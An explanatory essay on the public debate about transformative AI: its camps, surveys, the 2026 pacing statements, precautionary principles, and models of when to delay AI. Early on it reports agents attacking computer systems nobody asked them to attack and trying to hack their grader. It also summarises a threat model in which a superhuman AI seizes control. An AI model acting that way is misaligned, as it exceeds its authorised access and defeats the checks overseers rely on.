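# Optimism, Caution and Public Participation in the Debate about Transformative AI

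## The debate about transformative AI and who conducts it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, popularized the term in 2016 as a way to discuss very powerful AI without first settling how it would work or whether it would resemble a human mind. Steam power changed where people lived, how they worked and which states could dominate others. AI that changed society as much would qualify as transformative even if it remained very bad at some things any child can do.

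Frontier AI is a more practical term for the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a system at the frontier will probably not be there a year later. People disagree about whether today's frontier systems are already transformative, will lead to something that is, or will prove to be one more useful invention.

Recent progress has made that disagreement urgent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from barely producing a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of those companies, also cites breakthroughs in research mathematics. Models also work as agents, taking long series of actions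 on a computer without a person approving each one. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, which Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents.

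Journalists tend to sort the people who argue about transformative AI into optimists and pessimists, or "doomers". This framing emphasizes mood and leaves out what people expect to happen and what they want done about it, even though people who share a mood often differ on both.

### Forecast, attitude and policy

"Optimism" can mean a forecast, such as that AI will cure diseases or raise incomes. It can also mean hope, which can differ between people who make the same forecast, just as it can between patients with the same odds. Or it can mean a policy stance, the wish to build faster and regulate less. "Caution" can likewise mean an expectation of harm, a feeling of worry, or a wish to restrain AI development.

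A forecast about AI does not logically imply a policy. People who expect great benefits have reason to want speed only if they also believe that the harm from delay outweighs the risks of haste. Expecting danger justifies a slowdown only if a slowdown is possible and somebody would use the time well. Much of the argument is about these further assumptions, which the labels "optimistic" and "cautious" obscure.

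Amodei forecasts both great benefits and serious dangers from AI, is hopeful about the outcome, and wants to slow development down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance". Amodei also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. An earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), professes deep belief in humanity's ability to prevail and warns against "doomerism", a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

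Amodei has changed his view of whether a pause in AI development would be useful. When others proposed one in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be of some use. The benefits he expects from AI have not changed.

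Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has argued for years that current kinds of language models will not reach general intelligence by themselves. Marcus also told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the United States needed an agency to review AI systems for safety before wide release. A low forecast is consistent with support for strict rules, because unreliable software in wide use can do plenty of harm. Marcus is hard to place on a scale from optimist to pessimist, because someone who expects little from the technology is neither an optimist about it nor much of a doomer.

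*VET* (Morris, 2026) proposes sorting public talk about AI by valence (how good or bad the speaker takes AI to be), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast things will move). Trajectory covers technical progress, adoption and impact on people's lives, and these can proceed at very different speeds. Robotaxis, for example, drive more safely than people do, by their operators' figures, but regulation, infrastructure and public distrust have limited them to some cities. A person can therefore expect AI to become very capable and still expect it to change people's lives slowly.

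Valence corresponds roughly to attitude, and effectiveness and trajectory to forecast. Morris's scheme has no axis for policy. It classifies what people publish. Morris files Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* under "AI Hype", then names Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk discussed under "AI Doom". This is not a problem when classifying texts, but a classification of people would put two of the most influential participants in opposite corners at once.

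### The camps

The same four camps appear in most descriptions of the debate. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one representative text from each of three camps, examining what future the text describes, whose interests it serves and how much choice it leaves to people. One text per camp is a small sample, and manifestos are by nature more extreme than the people who agree with them, but the comparison shows the reasoning behind each position.

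Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. In their representative text, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that growth is the source of everything good and that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". On this view, markets discover what people need better than planners do, and regulation causes deaths by holding back cures and wealth. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that Andreessen treats optimism as a moral duty and tends to dismiss worries about inequality or safety as the prejudices of Luddites and communists. The underlying argument doesn't depend on these insults. If a technology will save many lives, then each year of delay leads to deaths it would have prevented, even if nobody can identify the people who died because of the delay.

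The people worried about catastrophe share much of the accelerationists' technical forecast but draw the opposite conclusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argues that an AI more intelligent than humans would pursue its own goals, gather resources and control to achieve them, and destroy humanity either deliberately or as a side effect. It wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, with an "off switch" ready. MIRI is at the extreme end of this camp. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom close to 100%, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has at various times said 10%, 20% and 50%, by Morris's account. Some who signed the 2023 extinction statement may have meant only that the risk was above zero. The camp's proposals therefore range from more safety research to a complete stop.

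Critics of present harms think both of these groups focus on the wrong problems. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the third party in the comparison, considers surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias the pressing problems, and holds that communities should be able to refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who largely side with this camp in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), cite software that marks down résumés with feminine wording and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. The critics' strongest argument is that the harms they describe have already happened to identifiable people, whereas extinction is a hypothesis. Oldenburg and Papyshev identify a weakness in some of this scholarship, which treats injustice as so deeply embedded in AI that reform begins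 to look futile. In practice, however, the camp has been active, and its concerns helped to shape the European Union's AI Act.

A final group expects ordinary technological change. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, calls them normalizers and suspects that they make up most of the supposed optimists. Yglesias argues that most people who scoff at doom doubt that superintelligence is coming, rather than having examined it closely and judged it safe, and so they continue the arguments they were already having about social media and cryptocurrency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most careful case for a view of this kind, in which firms and institutions take decades to absorb even a powerful technology. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, applies this view to government, arguing that the transition will happen in procurement rules,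 licensing boards, courts and school districts, where utopian speeches and estimates of doom are not much help.

Some parts of the normalizers' forecast have aged better than others. Models now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so doubts about what they can do are much harder to sustain than in August 2024, when it was easy to regard AI as the latest Silicon Valley hype cycle. Doubts about how quickly the rest of society will change have held up better, which is a good reason to treat effectiveness and trajectory as separate questions.

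### Why a single line misplaces people

*The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a blog post from August 2023, explains why these camps don't fit on a single scale from hopeful to fearful. It describes three sides, called boosters, doomers and realists, which match the accelerationists, the people worried about catastrophe and the critics of present harms. On any given question, two of them tend to side against the third, but the alliances keep changing.

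| Question | Accelerationists | People worried about catastrophe | Critics of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI match people at most tasks within a few years? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should the risk of human extinction shape policy now? | No | Yes | No |
| Is too little regulation a greater danger than too much? | No | Yes | Yes |

The three camps in the table can't be ordered along a single line so that every question divides them at one point, with the yeses on one side and the noes on the other. In any such ordering, the middle camp would always share its answer with at least one of the others. But in the table, each camp disagrees with both of the others on one question.

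The Munk Debate on AI, held in Toronto in June 2023, showed how confusing the wider debate is for an audience. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed them for conflicting reasons. LeCun thought AI was a wonderful technology whose problems engineers would solve, while Mitchell doubted that it was anywhere near powerful enough to pose such a threat and worried about disinformation and jobs.

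Three sides are still too few, because the heads of the AI companies, who call the technology gravely dangerous and build it anyway, fit none of them. Schneier and Sanders also count three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions*, but theirs are doomsayers, reformers and "warriors". The warriors argue from national security and competition with China, some out of conviction and some for money. That essay is about who would gain power under each faction's proposals, while the blog post is about which claims each camp accepts. The camps depend on the question, so any list of them, including the four above, is itself a way of framing the debate.

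Survey researchers have run into the same difficulty, since a single approval question would blur several distinct attitudes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences, asked respondents separate questions, answered on seven-point scales, about whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation, and whether their country should work with others on global problems at some cost to its sovereignty. The survey can thus record that a person both sees AI as an opportunity and wants it regulated. But the opportunity question still puts two attitudes on one scale, which runs from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". A respondent who expects a great deal of both has to answer near the middle, as someone with no opinion might.

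Even when a survey asks about different concerns separately, the analysis can combine them and hide the differences. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), most studies take one attitude score and estimate how factors such as age and education affect it on average, which assumes that opinion varies smoothly around a single peak. If half the people in a town feared biased algorithms but not job losses, and the other half feared job losses but not biased algorithms, the average would show moderate worry about both, a view no resident would hold. The study instead looks for groups of people whose concerns fit together in distinct ways. It also bears on the often-reported gap between expert and public opinion, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the poll asked about expectations, feelings or rules.

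### Who has been in the room

Technologists, here meaning people who build, fund or do technical research on AI, have dominated the best-known meetings on the subject. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, invited more than a hundred people to the Asilomar conference centre in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of their own research. Most were AI researchers, and the rest included economists, lawyers, philosophers and company leaders. They produced 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk, and the institute included only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The principles call for AI to serve widely shared ideals and the good of all humanity, but the institute measured agreement only among the people it had invited.

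In 2023 the US Senate consulted a somewhat wider group, through nine AI Insight Forums that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held between September and December. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the session on 13 September. Schumer also invited Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, along with civil-rights leaders, a teachers' union president and researchers who study algorithmic harm. Such people are stakeholders, meaning people or organisations with a recognised interest in a decision. But Schumer closed the session to the press and public, and the more than twenty speakers had only minutes each. Frazier remembers the senators hearing "extensively about the existential risks", and thinks that throughout this period extreme scenarios crowded out the silent majority who had joined neither camp. The guest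 list weakens that complaint a little, since Shuler and the civil-rights leaders came to talk about work and discrimination.

Governments then took up the subject at international summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Companies and academics were well represented there, but civil society was much less so. More than a hundred unions, campaign groups and individuals had written to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak beforehand to protest that the organisers had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments. The summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 were far larger and gave more space to economic development and public services.

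None of these events was a deliberation among ordinary citizens. Political scientists define deliberation as discussion in which participants receive information, hear opposing arguments and give reasons before they judge. The Asilomar guests arguably did this among themselves, but most of the Senate's witnesses and the summit delegates came to state positions they already held. Oldenburg and Papyshev go further and accuse prominent thinkers on existential risk, including Tegmark, of preferring governance by experts and sidelining democratic deliberation. The accusation is broad, but the Asilomar guest list offers little evidence against it.

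### From the employees' statement to the November statement

In the second half of 2026 the debate moved beyond conferences, and some of its best-known participants changed positions. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a joint appeal to the US government. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the statement's own page later listed 1,171. By September the count had passed 1,300, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

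*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement these employees signed, warns that automated AI research could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country will slow down alone. It requests American support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace such research. This would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one, so the request is more modest than the call for an international slowdown that Landemore and Tang describe. The signatories' personal comments beneath the statement show a range of positions. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

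Amodei asked for the slowdown itself on 12 September. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
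- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei describes pacing as giving companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, and stresses that this does not mean halting technical progress. Amodei also writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation, but does not specify who would organise it.

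Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Suspicion followed just as quickly, with the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya reading the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz also noted that Anthropic buys a great deal of data-centre capacity from Musk, and found it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake while unsure what their rivals would do.

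In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asks why Amodei should have any special part in setting the pace. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. That interest alone does not make a proposal wrong, and employee-like access for evaluators would be worth having whoever proposed it. The interest matters more for limits on the rate of progress, because the leading company keeps its lead when everyone slows together.

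Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It outlines legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. It also defends Anthropic's underlying strategy, a "race to the top" in which a successful and careful company influences its competitors to adopt better practices. Amodei concedes a tension in this strategy, because a company has more influence when it leads, but by leading it speeds up the whole field.

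The critics who published *The MisAnthropic Statement* that same month considered this tension disqualifying. The statement appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in an offering that raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves itself. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". One of the pledges was a unilateral commitment to pause, which Anthropic had dropped in February, as *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

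The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement, though its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says it "joined" a coalition. The odd mix of signatories included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos; Marcus; and Rumman Chowdhury, a prominent critic of algorithmic bias. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". They could agree here because the statement judges one company's honesty and ambition and proposes no speed for AI development. People can distrust Anthropic's power whether they want AI sooner, later or never.

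The statement's page also names people from well outside the industry, including mathematicians, two novelists, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Nearly everyone named is a professor, founder, author or head of an organisation. Anyone else could sign through a web form, and by 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, all self-selected.

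## How much caution uncertainty justifies

Nobody can yet measure the chance that transformative AI will end in catastrophe. Some people think developers should therefore hold back until they know more. Others think a fear nobody can substantiate is a poor reason to give up cures and wealth. Regulators and philosophers had much the same argument about chemicals, power stations and the climate, and most of the rules people now propose for AI come from those disputes.

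### The precautionary principle and its rivals

The precautionary principle is a family of rules which hold that a possible serious harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars governments from citing "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

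The weak version of the precautionary principle rules out lack of full certainty as an excuse for inaction, but a government may still reject a measure for other reasons, such as that it costs too much. Few people object to this version, because they make almost every decision about safety, from seat belts to flood defences, without full certainty. It defeats the argument that AI rules must wait for proof of danger, but gives little help in choosing the rules.

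The strong version of the precautionary principle treats uncertainty itself as a reason to act and puts the burden of proof on the innovator. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists took this position in the Wingspread Statement, drawn up in Wisconsin in 1998. Under this rule, a company would have to show that a new model is safe before releasing it, roughly as drug companies do with medicines. But nobody can prove that a product has no harmful effects, so in practice the rule's strictness depends on how much evidence the regulator will accept.

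The opposite rule, which the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation", lets people try new technologies by default and requires anyone who wants to stop them to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Part of the argument for it is that people discover most of a technology's faults by using it, so demanding safety in advance can prevent the experience needed to make the technology safe. Learning through use works well when mistakes are small and correctable, but much less well when a mistake would kill everyone. Thierer accepts precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, but only if the harm is also tangible and immediate, and people dispute whether the harm from AI would be.

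The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything if applied consistently. A nuclear reactor might melt down, so the principle forbids building one. It also forbids the coal plant that would replace the reactor, because coal pollutes the air and warms the climate, and going without electricity is dangerous too. A regulator who demands more trials of a drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with the disease. Sunstein concludes that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

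Defenders have replied by narrowing the precautionary principle. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster cites Daniel Steel, who thinks the principle can survive Sunstein's criticism. Steel requires consistency, meaning that a precaution must pass the same test that the risky activity failed. If a version of the principle forbids both a nuclear reactor and a coal plant, it cannot recommend replacing one with the other.

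Stephen Gardiner proposed a different restriction in 2006, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under Gardiner's principle, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) calls Gardiner's paper seminal and observes that more and more people advocate a principle of this kind for catastrophes.

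Gardiner also requires that the catastrophe be a realistic possibility, and Hopster finds that scholars of the subject agree on this condition. Without it, anyone could invent a story in which the precaution itself destroys the world, and Sunstein's objection would apply again. LSE's *Risky Business* recommends another restricted version, by Rupert Read and colleagues, which separates systemic, global risks from local ones. Presumably, ordinary regulation would then cover biased hiring software, and precaution would apply to a swarm of agents spreading across the internet.

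*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution. It therefore rejects Gardiner's principle in favour of a collection of practices taken from navigation.

AI fits Gardiner's first condition fairly well, since estimates of the chance of doom run from almost nothing to almost 100%. It fits the second badly, because a person dying of a disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about the gains. The cautious option may not guarantee a tolerable minimum either, if Amodei is right that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. So restricted precaution escapes Sunstein's objection in general, but with AI both sides can still point to a catastrophe, and choosing between them requires judging how likely each catastrophe is.

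### Waiting to learn

Those likelihoods may become clearer with time, though perhaps too late to help. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, firms, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city planner could easily have kept cars out of the centre but had no particular reason to. Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and choosing technologies and designs that people can still correct after discovering a mistake.

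Both halves of the Collingridge dilemma are visible in AI. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth pausing to study. By 2026, researchers could learn more from the models, but the companies had come to depend on them for most of their programming. Some choices are even harder to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone can keep a copy.

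The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when one of the options is irreversible. Suppose a dam would be worth 55, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. The valley is worth 50 on average, so someone who must decide today should build the dam. But if the valley's true worth will be known next year, they can wait, then build the dam if the valley is worthless and preserve the valley if it is worth 100. Waiting yields 77.5 on average, so it is better than building today as long as the delay costs less than 22.5.

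This "option value" exists even for people who aren't risk-averse, because the calculation averages the possible outcomes without giving bad ones extra weight. It depends on the information arriving and on somebody being free to act on it. It doesn't always favour delay, because delay also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure.

### When a delay pays

A simple calculation puts these considerations together. Suppose that releasing an AI system would cause a catastrophe with probability p, and that the catastrophe would cost L. A delay costs c, mainly in postponed benefits, and reveals the danger in time with probability d. Immediate release then has an expected loss of p × L. With the delay, the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L, because some dangers get through anyway. The delay pays when

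p × d × L > c

Suppose L is 1,000 and c is 5, in the same unit. If the delay is certain to reveal the danger (d = 1), it is justified when p exceeds 0.5%. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the danger (d = 0.1), p has to exceed 5%. Two people who both put the risk at 2% can therefore disagree about the delay if they have different estimates of d, without either being more fearful.

The formula assumes there are no false alarms. Suppose instead that the delay has a 5% chance of making a safe system look dangerous, and that people would then give up benefits worth 100. This adds about 5 to the expected loss from the delay and roughly doubles the lower threshold, to 1%. The formula also assumes that no other company or country releases the same system during the delay. If one does, discovering the danger prevents much less harm, which in effect lowers d.

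Optimists and cautious people argue in public mostly about p, but they dispute all four quantities:

- **p, the chance of catastrophe.** Normalizers think it tiny and MIRI thinks it close to certain, at least for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.
- **L, the loss.** Someone who counts only people now alive will arrive at a far smaller figure than someone who also counts all the generations that would never be born. If L is 1,000,000, the threshold with d = 1 falls to 0.0005%, and nearly any delay seems worthwhile.
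- **c, the cost of delay.** Accelerationists think it enormous because of the lives that earlier cures would save. Raising c from 5 to 50 raises the two thresholds to 5% and 50%.
- **d, the chance of learning in time.** Amodei's change of mind about pausing is mainly a change in d.

Critics who focus on present harms would use a smaller loss L and a probability p near 1, because the harms they describe are already happening. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for frontier AI, but earlier technologies offer some evidence of how often precaution goes wrong and how much is lost when it does.

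### False alarms and Germany's reactors

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), examined 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

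Only four cases qualified:

- the American decision to plant extra maize in 1971, against a blight that then did little damage
- the mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation.

In about a third of the 88 cases, the risk was real, as with acid rain. In another third, the science was unsettled, as with long-term use of mobile phones. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the activity carried some other risk, or the precaution itself created a new one.

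The swine flu case shows that sensible people can raise a false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the syndrome was several times more common among the vaccinated. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner consider Ford's decision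 defensible on the evidence of the time.

They conclude that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced", which claims too much. Their 88 cases come largely from books and articles complaining about regulation rather than from a sample of precautionary rules, so four in 88 can't be taken as the rate at which such rules prove unnecessary. Their standard of proof also favours caution, because a harmless product can stay in the unsettled group for decades, and precaution is meant for cases where the science is unsettled. They don't count the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government withdrew the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. And no list of this kind could include the inventions that people abandoned because of the rules.

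A larger problem is that the definition of a false alarm depends only on whether the danger was real, not on whether the precaution did more harm than good. Hansen and Tickner do not count the halt in American reactor building after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a false alarm, partly because radioactive waste and high costs were also concerns. They are right about those concerns, but deciding whether the halt was wise would also require knowing how the power stations built instead affected people's health. The count does establish the more modest point that critics of precaution have relied on many bad examples.

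Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and later closed the rest. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses a model trained on hourly data to estimate how much each power plant would have produced had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The estimated cost to society is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution.

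The estimate has come down over time. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at $12 billion a year in a January 2020 working paper, and a version from the month before was the source of the Washington Examiner headline *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The phase-out also has benefits, namely avoided accidents and less waste to store, which Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, concedes are hard to measure. Still, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that a policymaker would have to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably for these benefits to exceed the costs.

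In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that one reason is visibility, since people remember Chernobyl but can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. This is the selective attention Sunstein described. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, the phase-out would not even count as a false alarm, because reactors do sometimes melt down. The result depends heavily on coal having replaced the lost nuclear power, and a country that had closed its coal plants first would have suffered much less harm. A delay in AI likewise raises the question of what people will use, and what they will die of, in the meantime.

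### Models of when to delay advanced AI

Several recent models try to answer it for AI that could transform the economy or greatly lengthen life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% for each year that it runs, and carries a probability δ of ending humanity in each of those years. It is best to keep the AI running until

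v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10 and the AI is worth running. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, already less than 6, and society should switch the AI off at once. Jones calls these two values of δ "completely made up", so the answer turns on a difference that nobody is in a position to detect.

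Even at 1%, the best running time depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, which economists measure with a curvature parameter, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Society would become 55 times richer but face a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as income grows, so it is best to stop after four and a half years, when society would be 57% richer and would have faced a 4% chance of extinction.

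In the second model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking for several kinds of reward.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble, because people are already fairly close to the limit of how much wealth can improve their lives. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because extinction would also take away years of life, and the value of those years doesn't shrink as people get richer. On these assumptions, optimists therefore have a stronger argument when they talk about cures than when they talk about growth.

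Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but recognises that many people would find extinction worse. Counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risks. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which Jones acknowledges might be the best course. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. A correction in August 2025 reported a coding error in the original results on pausing. With the error fixed, a pause is optimal for some settings.

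Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, gives a rule of thumb for when to delay launching artificial general intelligence (AGI). Waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the risk from other catastrophes. For example, if the chance of success would rise from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, and other catastrophes pose a 1% risk to humanity that year, it is better to wait. Binder was surprised by how easily AI risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and worried that even higher risks would be rational for selfish actors, who value only their own survival.

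The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a model that is much more favourable to building it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone would then lengthen the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, that is, if x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

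These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When safety research can reduce the risk, a delay is often better, and how long it should be depends on how fast the research progresses. The figures below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are for the case where future years count as much as present ones.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
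|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Slow safety research favours an immediate launch for the same reason that a low d does in the delay calculation, because people would die during the wait while researchers learned little. This is an uncomfortable result, since it means that worse prospects for safety research give us less reason to wait for it, unless the initial risk is very high.

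Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have a system ready but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. This would get around the Collingridge dilemma, provided that developers can still stop that late. Across eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years. The short pauses depend on an assumed burst of progress, with risk falling at 70% a year for the first few months, and nobody knows whether that will happen. Safety tests improve the outcome further by letting the launch date depend on the results. In one scenario they double the average wait, from 1.5 to 3 years, and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

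The argument's greatest weakness is that Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work, and in a reply beneath the online version, he apparently declines to defend this restriction as correct. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse without making a few years' delay much worse. The 97% limit is also based on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at seventy, but he grants that someone who holds it should want considerably more delay.

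Bostrom also warns that a real pause could go worse than the one in the model. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, shift the work to less careful developers, or turn into a permanent ban. He gives no estimate of how likely these outcomes are, but they belong in c or d for anyone proposing an actual pause.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick have less time to wait and the poor have less to lose, so their best date is earlier than that of people who are young, healthy and comfortable. He concludes that giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch forward. Jones similarly finds that poorer people would accept larger gambles for higher living standards. But people don't always want what is best for themselves. An old woman who would gain from an early launch might still prefer to wait for her grandchildren's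 sake.

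## What optimistic and cautionary messages do to public opinion

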